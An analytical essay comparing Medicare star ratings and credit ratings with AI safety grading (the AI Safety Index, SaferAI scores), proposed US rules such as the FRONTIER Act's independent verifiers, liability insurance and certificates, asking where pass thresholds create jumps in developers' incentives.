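Drug plans without bonuses provide a rough comparison. In the 2027 ratings, about 22% of their members were in contracts with four stars or more, compared with 71% in Medicare Advantage. The bonus may be one reason for the difference. But there were only 41 drug-plan contracts, the agency rates them on fewer measures, and their 22% was up from 2% the year before.

The prediction therefore fits payments and mergers well, because they depend directly on the four-star rule, but it fits the number of contracts at each grade poorly. It also doesn't account for the premium increases that came before the bonus. MedPAC recommended that Congress replace the bonus with rewards that rise continuously with performance, so that no single star would matter so much. In April 2026, regulators instead dropped almost a dozen measures and returned to an older, more generous bonus system, which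 will pay insurers over $18 billion more in the next decade, according to Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *CMS finalizes Medicare Advantage star ratings overhaul*. A continuous reward would remove the jump in payments at four stars, but if customers still saw only ratings rounded to half stars, insurers just above each cutoff could still charge more than those just below it.

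## The safety grades AI developers receive and how they have responded

Safety grades for AI developers are much like Medicare star ratings before the bonuses began. They are public and journalists report them, but no payment or licence depends on them. If information alone produces small changes spread along a scale, developers should respond modestly at every grade, with no jump at any particular one.

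The best-known grades come from the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has published the index since 2024. The stated aim of the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) is to make companies' practices comparable, "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

### How the AI Safety Index turns judgements into letters

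The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the fourth edition of the index, grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Existential safety covers a company's preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The institute's staff collect public documents, news reports, test results and the companies' answers to a voluntary survey. Seven outside experts then grade each company from A+ to F in the areas they know well, and each expert decides how to weight the indicators.

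The letters convert to points as they do at US universities. An A is worth 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. The institute averages the experts' points in each area and then averages the six areas:

overall score = (sum of the six area scores) / 6.

Existential safety, with four indicators, therefore counts as much as information sharing, with ten.

To earn an overall letter grade, a company's average must reach that letter's full point value. A C requires 2.0 and a C+ requires 2.30, so OpenAI's 2.28 earned a C, although it is much closer to a C+. All 30 overall grades in the four editions fit this rule. The text of the 2026 report gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but the report's table and the Future of Life Institute's online scorecard both give a C.

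| Developer | Score | Grade | Nearest cut-off | Distance from it | Lowest area grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 2.7 | −0.04 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.3 | −0.02 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 2.0 | +0.01 | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.3 | +0.02 | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | 1.0 | −0.12 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | 1.0 | −0.13 | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.7 | −0.05 | F |
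| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.7 | −0.23 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.7 | −0.37 | F |

Five of the nine scores are within 0.05 of a cut-off, but this isn't a sign of bunching, because three of the five are just below the cut-off and developers aiming for a letter grade would end up just above it. The cut-offs are also only 0.3 or 0.4 apart over most of the scale, so two or three scores would fall this close by chance.

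Small disagreements among the experts can therefore change an overall letter grade. If all seven had graded every area, each overall score would be based on 42 individual grades, and raising one of them by 0.3 points would add about 0.007 to the score. Around three such changes would have given OpenAI a C+. Not every expert grades every area, so each individual grade counts for more. The institute keeps these grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

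The conversion to points also has a large step at the bottom. The gap between D- and F is 0.7 points, while every other one-notch gap is 0.3 or 0.4. A company that does almost nothing in an area can therefore gain more by rising from F to D- than a better company gains by rising one notch. F is also the only grade that the institute describes as failing, so the boundary between F and D- is the closest thing the Index has to a pass mark, although no rule uses it as one.

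### SaferAI's percentages

SaferAI, another nonprofit, grades only the safety frameworks that developers publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve companies on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it treats them and who is responsible for decisions. One researcher scores each criterion, and two others then check that the scores are consistent between companies.

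Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI got 33%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The scores are low partly because SaferAI takes its standards from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 54%.

SaferAI scores each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. The first step above zero adds only 10 points, while the middle steps add 25 each. In the Index, by contrast, leaving the bottom grade brings the largest gain. A company that added one vague sentence on a neglected topic would gain little from SaferAI, which also marks down phrases such as "we may consider".

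However, SaferAI's ratings assume that companies will keep their promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying safety document that its framework had promised. A company could raise its score by writing a stronger promise and then break that promise. SaferAI also has a conflict of interest similar to those in credit ratings. It discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24%.

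The two graders disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI puts Meta one percentage point ahead because Meta's framework describes threats in more detail and makes firmer commitments to monitor models after release. The Index puts Google DeepMind 0.69 points ahead, a difference of two letters, because it also covers research, testing and transparency. Credit agencies that disagree about a company are still all trying to predict whether it will repay its debts. These two graders measure different things, so a customer who wanted a "safe" developer would first have to decide which of those things mattered.

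### Averages and the weakest-stage rule

Strength in one area makes up for weakness in another when the overall grade is an average, but not under a weakest-stage rule, where the overall grade is the grade of the worst stage.

The choice between them arises whenever a grader has to turn many findings into one verdict. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a method for assessing a single AI system, from the decision to build it to the monitoring of its use. An assessor interviews the people involved, examines data and code, and rates both the process and its results at each stage as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. The whole system then gets one of four grades:

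1. The assessor did not have enough access to judge the system.
2. The system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. It meets the baseline but has not shown that it meets best practice.
4. It meets best practice.

The lowest grade describes the assessor's access, so a system with grade 1 may be better than one with grade 2. Averaging would be awkward for the other three grades, because a system with excellent data and almost no testing might average out as "basic", although few people would say that it met baseline expectations. Grading each system by its weakest stage would avoid this.

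Kim and colleagues tried their method on a tool for tagging business documents and one for allocating housing assistance, so it provides little evidence yet about the developers of the most advanced models. But the choice of rule makes a large difference to the Index's grades. If each company's overall grade were its lowest area grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. Meta and Mistral would get the same grade, even though their scores are almost a full point apart.

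The incentives would change too. If every expert raised Anthropic's governance score by a full point, its average would rise by 0.17 to 2.83, enough for a B-. Under the weakest-stage rule, its grade would stay at D+ until its existential safety improved. A company could no longer raise its grade by improving wherever that was easiest, as it can with an average, because only progress on its worst problem would count. The rule can also make the overall grade jump, because a company that fixed its one bad area would rise to the grade of its second-worst area.

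### Why an assurance level is not a safety grade

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade the audit rather than the developer. In one of their examples, a level 1 auditor tests a system for three weeks and finds no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor relies heavily on what the company says and would probably miss anything the company had hidden.

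Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

An audit's level may be indirectly linked to safety. While audits are voluntary, a developer with something to hide has a reason to avoid a deep one, so agreeing to level 2 could be a good sign. Brundage and colleagues also expect auditors to let companies fix problems before the results are published, which would make most published conclusions favourable. Both effects would encourage buyers to read the level as a safety score, which would mislead them when a thorough audit reached a bad conclusion.

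### Four editions of the Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has graded many of the same companies in all four editions, so we can follow their scores over time. *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) graded six developers. DeepSeek joined in *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), Alibaba Cloud in *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* (2025), and Mistral in 2026. The first two editions list Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu AI.

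| Developer | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| Z.ai | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
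| DeepSeek | | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| Mistral | | | | 0.33 (F) |

These figures contain 21 changes from one edition to the next, and the letter grade changed in 15 of them. The letters follow the scores fairly well. The score moved by at least 0.21 points in 14 of those 15 cases, and by 0.11 or less in the six cases where the letter stayed the same. The exception is OpenAI in 2026, which lost its plus when its score fell by 0.03 points. Alibaba Cloud kept its letter although its score fell by almost four times as much.

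News reports often repeat the letters without the scores. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each received a C, but not that their scores differed by 0.27 points. If readers respond only to the letters, a change of 0.03 points that crosses a grade boundary can matter more than a change of 0.11 points within a grade.

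The averages hide other changes. Between the last two editions, Anthropic's letter grade rose in four of the six areas and fell in the other two, but its overall score moved by only 0.01.

### Changes in the method and the panel

A company's score can change without any change at the company, because the indicators and panel members vary between editions. The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) used 42 indicators, and the next three used 33, 35 and 37. The panels had seven, six, eight and seven members, and only four people served on all of them.

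DeepSeek is the clearest reason for caution. Its score rose by 0.65 points in the second half of 2025 and then fell by 0.55, so its grade went from F to D and back to F. In the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute credited DeepSeek's employees with speaking more openly about the risks of advanced AI and the company with contributing to safety standards. But DeepSeek still had no published safety framework in 2026, a year after the institute had advised it to write one. Z.ai, the other Chinese company in both 2025 editions, had the second-largest rise that winter. The panel had just gained Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing, and the winter scorecard included an explanation of Chinese regulation. In the earlier edition, the institute had acknowledged that it graded companies on norms, such as self-governance, that are much less prominent in Chinese business. I suspect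 much of the two companies' improvement that winter reflects a better-informed panel.

Moving a single indicator between categories can affect a company's grades. Anthropic's governance grade fell from A- to B- between the two 2025 editions, although the company had shared more about its whistleblower policy. The institute had also moved lobbying on AI regulation from governance to information sharing. It judged Anthropic relatively supportive of regulation, so the move probably lowered the company's governance score somewhat.

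Events outside the Index also affect grades. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) attributes much of that winter's drop in current-harms grades to incidents involving ChatGPT. OpenAI's grade in that area fell from B to C-, but its overall score rose by 0.21.

The last two editions are the easiest to compare because six of the seven experts in 2026 had also served for the winter edition, and 35 of the 37 indicators were the same. The two new indicators, both in the current harms category, cover a company's response to serious incidents and its military work.

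### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in 2026. Its grades improved in four areas and fell in current harms. The largest improvement was in information sharing, from D- to D+. The Future of Life Institute credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework and rewards for people who find dangerous faults in its models.

Meta also answered the institute's survey. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, had described Meta as the only US company that still refused, and the institute had advised it in the winter edition to take part as one way to raise its score with modest effort. This is one of the best-documented cases of a developer doing what a safety grader asked. But taking part in the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so some of Meta's improvement may come from cooperating with the Index. The survey also let Meta describe practices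 it may already have had.

xAI went the other way. It fell from fourth place to seventh and failed to return the survey for the first time since the first edition. Judging by its letters, about three-quarters of its fall came from governance, where it dropped from D to F, and information sharing, where it dropped from C to D. Those are areas where a missing survey reply could do particular harm, because companies used the survey to explain internal policies that they had not published. The experts had other complaints, too. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking the danger thresholds in its framework to decisions about releasing models.

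We can't tell from this whether xAI's safety work got worse, whether it disclosed less, or both. If low grades push companies to improve, xAI should have felt that pressure after its two D grades in 2025, but it seems to have disengaged instead.

### What developers did after earlier grades

Survey replies are the simplest measure of whether companies take the Index seriously. Three of seven developers replied in summer 2025, five of eight that winter and five of nine in 2026. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that this "shows that they care" and that the survey was affecting companies' internal discussions. He may well know about such discussions, but he is also the grader, and he gave no example that others could check. The number of replies stayed at five in 2026 because Meta started replying and xAI stopped.

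Whistleblowing policies provide a better test, because the institute gave specific advice and later checked the result. In July 2025 it advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their full policies, as OpenAI had done. By the 2026 edition, Anthropic had published its policy. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details or described related arrangements, while xAI had done neither. Tegmark told Kulp that Google's new openness about its policy was an example of progress.

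Some influence is plausible here because the advice was specific and came before the action, but this is only one published policy out of four. Developers also faced other pressures. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI had published its own policy only after journalists revealed that it restricted employees from criticising the company. California also passed a law in 2025 requiring developers of the most advanced AI to disclose safety information, so Anthropic might have published its policy even if it had not been graded.

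Fuller safety frameworks are also hard to attribute to the grades. Five of the nine developers published or updated theirs before the 2026 edition, and the institute itself links this to approaching legal deadlines in the US and the European Union. Most of the companies SaferAI graded had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks, before either grader had issued its first scores.

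Meta's rise in SaferAI's ratings is another apparent success. Its score went from 14% to 22% between 2024 and 2025, according to MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). Meta overtook Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as high in the first round. But SaferAI had changed what it assessed, although Semafor described the second round as the same analysis. The first round counted all public documents, including research papers and reports on individual models, while the second counted only frameworks. That change would hurt a company with much published research and a vague framework, which is roughly how SaferAI sees Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind objected that the report missed some of its safety work. Meta's new framework probably helped its score, but the change in ranking is poor evidence that Meta responded to its first grade.

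### Weakened promises to pause

The strongest evidence that the Index has not had much influence is developers' reported retreat from promises to pause. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all made some commitment to stop developing or releasing a model if it came too close to a danger threshold. The Future of Life Institute reported that by mid-2026 all four had weakened or abandoned these commitments, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. One of the institute's experts wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

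These companies knew that a public grader would examine their frameworks, and they weakened them anyway. Possibly they would have gone further without the Index. But the grades hardly punished them:

| Developer | Safety framework grade, Winter 2025 | Safety framework grade, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |

Two of the four companies got better grades in the area where they had withdrawn a promise, and only Google DeepMind got a worse one. The experts liked other parts of the new frameworks, such as Anthropic's more detailed definitions and its provision for outside reviews. An expert who weighs several improvements against one serious retreat can reasonably give a higher grade. But a developer may conclude that it can drop an expensive commitment and make up the points with better documentation. This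 would be harder under a weakest-stage rule, provided the commitment to pause counted as a separate stage.

SaferAI might have been harsher, because its method marks down discretionary wording. But it graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, so the 34% does not reflect the change.

### Replies from companies, customers and insurers

The companies have said little about their grades, and the replies reported here don't mention any changes made because of them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not respond when TIME asked about the 2024 edition. After the Winter 2025 edition, xAI sent what appeared to be an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies", and the other seven developers gave no immediate comment, according to a news story carried by LexisNexis. In 2026 Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models for others to modify,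 since their customers can add their own safeguards.

Mistral's objection about what the Index measures is reasonable, and Axios also noted that several of the experts are prominent critics of the industry. Such doubts give a company an excuse to ignore a bad grade, and they might also make customers hesitate to rely on the grades.

There is no clear public case of a customer, investor or insurer acting on a safety grade, though private decisions could go unrecorded, for example if a large company dropped a supplier with an F without announcing it. SaferAI writes that investors could use its scores to judge their exposure to AI risks. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) recommended the Index for comparing how well suppliers govern themselves, but warned that it does not certify how safely any particular model performs. A buyer choosing a model for a hospital would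 need information about the model's safety more than about its supplier's governance.

No study appears to have isolated the effect of a safety grade on any of these groups. The institute grades nearly all the leading developers at once, so there are few similar ungraded companies to compare them with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites research suggesting that developers often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. This research makes a response to safety grades more plausible but doesn't show that a C+ had an effect that a C would not have had.

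## Pass thresholds in AI law, insurance and purchasing

No law or bill on advanced AI in the United States or the European Union appears to set a minimum safety grade. Several set a standard that a developer either meets or fails, and some would have an outside body decide whether the developer meets it. Such a standard can work as a pass threshold without a published grade, as long as developers who meet it are treated differently from those who fail.

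### The standard in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed example is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill covering AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer's duties depend on its size over the previous three years:

| Tier | Size | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained such a model | None, but it must report on new models and serious incidents |
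| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment of whether its safety measures are adequate |

An independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Department of Commerce, would carry out the assessments in the last row. The tiers also create jumps, but these depend on a company's size rather than its safety. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, points out that a start-up could spend well over $10 billion and still avoid an IVO assessment if it had no revenue yet.

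The IVO judges whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Mitigation is acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. If p is the yearly probability of a catastrophe, L the loss it would cause and B the model's expected yearly benefit, one natural reading of the test is

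p × L < B.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. A model with benefits of $5 billion a year would pass at any probability of catastrophe below 5%, while a model with benefits of $1 billion a year would need a probability below 1%. Two equally dangerous models could therefore get opposite verdicts, and a developer might pass by making its model more useful instead of safer. The bill gives no formula, so an IVO could interpret the test more strictly. IVOs would also propose their own benchmarks and methods for the Department to approve, so two IVOs could disagree about the same developer. These differences would spread the effective threshold over a range of safety levels, as buyers with different minimum grades do.

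The bill would require IVOs' reports to contain a detailed assessment, a list of weaknesses and recommended corrections, but not a grade. The Department would set minimum requirements for these reports, so it could presumably add a grade.

### Two lines with different consequences

An IVO would report at least every six months, to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will correct any weaknesses. The IVO would have another seven days to state whether those plans are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a redacted version of it and send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion on the plans.

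A developer that failed to hire an IVO, denied it access or missed these deadlines could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill lists no penalty for a bad assessment, so a developer could apparently publish an assessment that its safeguards are inadequate, promise to fix only some of the weaknesses, and owe nothing. The Department might close part of this gap, since its regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". A developer that broke its own safety framework could also face daily penalties under a different section.

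The severe consequences begin at a lower level of safety. If an IVO finds that a model has a shortcoming that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. With or without a referral, the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Defying such an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

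| IVO's finding | Main legal consequence for the developer |
|---|---|
| Adequate | Another assessment within six months |
| Inadequate, but no imminent catastrophe | Published findings and a formal reply |
| Inadequate, with an imminent catastrophe | Referral within 72 hours and possible suspension |

This resembles the displaced series among the invented examples, because the largest step isn't at the official standard. A researcher who compared developers just above and just below "acceptable" might find almost no difference in their legal treatment. The lower step can also be partial, since an order can cover only certain users, purposes or ways of accessing the model.

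Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted the IVO model, welcomed the bill but asked Congress to let the government push companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Fining companies for every uncorrected weakness would replace the single large step with several smaller ones, while fining them for any finding of "inadequate" would create a jump at the official standard.

### The bill's progress and its rivals

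The FRONTIER Act was still a bill in early December 2026. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), six members from both parties sponsored it, and the House referred it to two committees on July 23. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September. After an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, he also hoped to add rules on containing models. On November 19, another sponsor, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The revision may change the July terms described above.

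The bill also has two competitors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills that would each create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. One competitor is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft whose sponsors had published an outline (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The other is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model.

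Of the three, the MONITOR Act comes closest to a textbook pass threshold. A developer could sell its model to everyone if it narrowly won approval, but to no one if it narrowly missed. Hashim and colleagues write that the act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, so developers may already face such a jump without a statute. They also report that the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. That deadline separates developers by whether they have an auditor, regardless of what the auditor finds.

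### State laws and the EU's rules

The rules that Congress and the states have argued over mostly require disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 around spring 2026, shortly before the first draft of the federal bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Illinois laws passed that spring usually take effect in January 2027.

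SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. They must explain how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require them to hire an auditor. The FRONTIER Act would go further with a yearly compliance audit, but the audit would check only whether a developer keeps its own promises. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass more easily than one with an ambitious framework.

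The EU's rules for general-purpose AI have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice adds outside evaluation in many cases. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. Withdrawal would be a very large jump in consequences, but the Commission would decide on it case by case, not from a grade.

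Congress could also replace these separate standards with one. OpenAI proposed writing the three states' requirements into federal law and then barring states from adding their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The July FRONTIER Act had a similar aim, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names all three laws as targets. In September, opponents including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for a federal minimum that states could exceed, along with binding standards set by the government. Hashim and colleagues report that by December, none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws.

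The outcome of this dispute affects the shape of the response as well as its strength. If one federal standard determined access to the whole US market, a developer's US sales would change sharply at a single threshold. If states set different standards, a developer could lose access to one state at a time, and its sales would change more gradually. The differences between states would matter less if developers met the strictest state's standard everywhere, as companies often do when separate versions of a product cost too much.

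### Who chooses the verifier

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay their own IVOs. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that this gives IVOs a financial reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies face the same problem when companies shop for the highest rating.

Shopping among IVOs would help borderline developers most. Suppose there are five IVOs, and a borderline developer has an independent 20% chance of passing at each. If the government assigned the IVO, the developer would have a 20% chance of passing. If the developer could find out each IVO's likely verdict before hiring one, its chance of finding at least one that would pass it would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A much weaker developer, with a 2% chance at each IVO, would raise its chance only to about 10%. Shopping therefore in effect lowers the threshold without removing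 it.

King argues that letting developers choose their verifier would create competition, which would attract talented people and reward good work. He says no developer wants a verifier that is slow, incompetent or more expensive. That is probably true, but a lenient verifier can also be fast, competent and cheap. His stronger argument is that an IVO could lose its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if models the IVO had verified failed to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

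That exception gives IVOs a reason to report every weakness they can find, which may limit their leniency. It could also fill reports with minor warnings and make them harder for customers to use. The threat works only if someone discovers the failure, and a developer may have inadequate safeguards for years without causing a catastrophe. Commerce might also hesitate to shut down one of the few qualified IVOs.

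The bill forbids payments that depend on the result of the yearly compliance audits, but it leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to later regulations, although an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. It also protects IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* adds that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, so an employee who knew that a developer had misled its IVO would have no dedicated channel for reporting it.

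The government could assign IVOs to developers, who would still pay for them. This would remove most of the reward for leniency but also weaken the competition that King and Fathom want.

### Liability insurance and graded premiums

The Institute for Law & AI proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk may have to pay for the damage, whereas an IVO that does so risks only its licence. Premiums can also reflect small differences in safety, which a licence or certificate cannot.

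Suppose an insurer offers $1 billion of cover and adds 25% to its expected claims for costs and profit. If q is the yearly chance of a claim for the full amount, the premium is

1.25 × q × $1 billion.

| Safety rating | q | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.0% | $12.5 million |
| Second lowest | 0.8% | $10 million |
| Second highest | 0.6% | $7.5 million |
| Highest | 0.4% | $5 million |

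Every step up in rating saves $2.5 million, so the response is even. But if no insurer will cover a developer with the lowest rating, that developer can continue uninsured where insurance is voluntary and must stop operating where the law requires it. Mandatory insurance therefore combines gradual prices with a jump at the lowest rating any insurer will cover, below which a developer cannot operate.

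Developers would shop among insurers too, and would need only one to accept them. But a lenient insurer pays for its mistakes, up to the limit of the policy. It has no incentive to reduce losses beyond that limit. For example, an insurer providing $1 billion of cover has no financial reason to reward a safeguard that cuts the damage from a possible catastrophe from $50 billion to $10 billion, because it would pay $1 billion either way. This is a serious weakness for risks as large as those the FRONTIER Act covers.

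Insurers also have little experience of large claims against AI developers. Until they have more, they might set premiums by revenue or type of customer and largely ignore safety. An insurer could save work by asking only whether a developer had a particular certificate. The premium would then change abruptly at the certificate's pass threshold, just as eligibility for a licence does.

### Certificates in court and in purchasing

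Some insurers have begun to link cover to certificates, though none is publicly known to set premiums by a developer's safety grade. The start-up AIUC, for example, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. The certificate applies to one product, not to everything its developer does.

The Institute for Law & AI reports that Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 creating a multiyear pilot in which a state department may approve up to five IVOs. A certificate from one of them would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it from liability. California's SB 813, which failed, would have protected certified developers from certain lawsuits. Full protection would make a certificate far more valuable than one that only counts in a company's favour, so Connecticut's law should produce a smaller jump at the pass threshold. The size of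 that jump will depend on how much weight judges and juries give the certificate.

In purchasing, customers can already ask for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Requiring one creates a jump in eligibility at the point of certification, but Anthropic and several other large developers have one, so the requirement would do little to distinguish between them. The standard also concerns a company's management processes more than the safety of any particular model.

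No government appears to require a minimum safety grade from AI suppliers yet. States could still have done so under the July FRONTIER Act, because its limits on state law exempted rules about what state governments buy. A large state could therefore create a pass threshold by refusing to buy from developers graded below C. No grader's scale has legal recognition, so the state would first have to choose one, and the choice would matter because graders disagree about some developers.

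### Where to expect a jump

If rules cause jumps and information alone usually doesn't, we can make a prediction for each of these arrangements that later evidence could contradict:

| Arrangement | Expected response | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval before release | Jump in market access at approval | Most approvals carry restrictions that tighten gradually as safety falls |
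| IVO assessment under the July FRONTIER Act | Little legal change at "acceptable", a large one at imminent risk | Officials restrict models soon after any finding of "inadequate" |
| Published audits and frameworks | Gradual response from customers | Customers leave after a negative verdict but ignore the weaknesses listed in positive reports |
| Insurance premiums | Gradual change in price | Insurers charge all the developers they accept about the same |
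| Mandatory insurance | Jump in access where the last insurer refuses | The government insures refused developers itself or exempts them |
| Certificate required by a large buyer | Jump in eligibility | The buyer often waives the requirement |

The third prediction is the least certain. A published IVO report contains far more than a pass or fail, but busy customers may read only the conclusion. Medicare insurers also raised premiums at star cutoffs before the ratings carried any bonus. If the AI market responded to the report's conclusion in a similar way, "inadequate" could become a commercial threshold even though the July bill attached no fine to it.

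If developers can't predict an IVO's verdict, their safety work should change more gradually than their access to customers. A gradual change would be less likely if every IVO used the same public benchmark and developers could run it themselves beforehand.

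## Where the comparison with credit ratings holds and where it fails

These predictions rest on an argument by analogy. Companies' debt changes gradually across the investment-grade line, even though access to some investors jumps there. Developers' safety behaviour should therefore also change gradually across a pass threshold, even if their access to some customers jumps. The argument works only if the two kinds of rating are alike in five respects:

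| Premise | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Developers adjust something that, like leverage, they choose by degrees and outsiders can measure |
| Loss | The people who use the grades lose money when a rated developer fails, so every notch matters to them |
| Users | Many users choose their own minimum grades |
| Calibration | Users can check the grades against what happens later |
| Raters | The raters' incentives don't distort safety grades much more than credit grades |

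If the loss or calibration premise is false, users have less reason to read the grades closely, but rules based on the grades have the same effect as before. Suppose a rule brings a developer 20 customers at the pass threshold, and information brings five more at every grade. The developer then gains 25 customers at the threshold, five times as many as at the grades beside it. If information brings only one customer per grade, the developer gains 21 customers at the threshold, 21 times as many as at the grades beside it. The jump is then much clearer, even though the total response is weaker.

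### What would take the place of leverage

A company chooses its leverage within the limits its lenders set, can change it by small amounts, and reports the underlying debt and assets in its accounts. Several of an AI developer's decisions could serve as the equivalent of leverage, but each has a drawback.

| Possible counterpart | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | The developer can change it by any amount | Developers can define safety work differently |
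| Release delay | It costs revenue, so it shows a real sacrifice | A model with fewer faults needs less delay |
| Scope of deployment | It affects how much harm a model can do | It often changes in large steps, such as from selected testers to the public |
| Insurance cover | The contract states an amount | It also depends on what insurers will offer |

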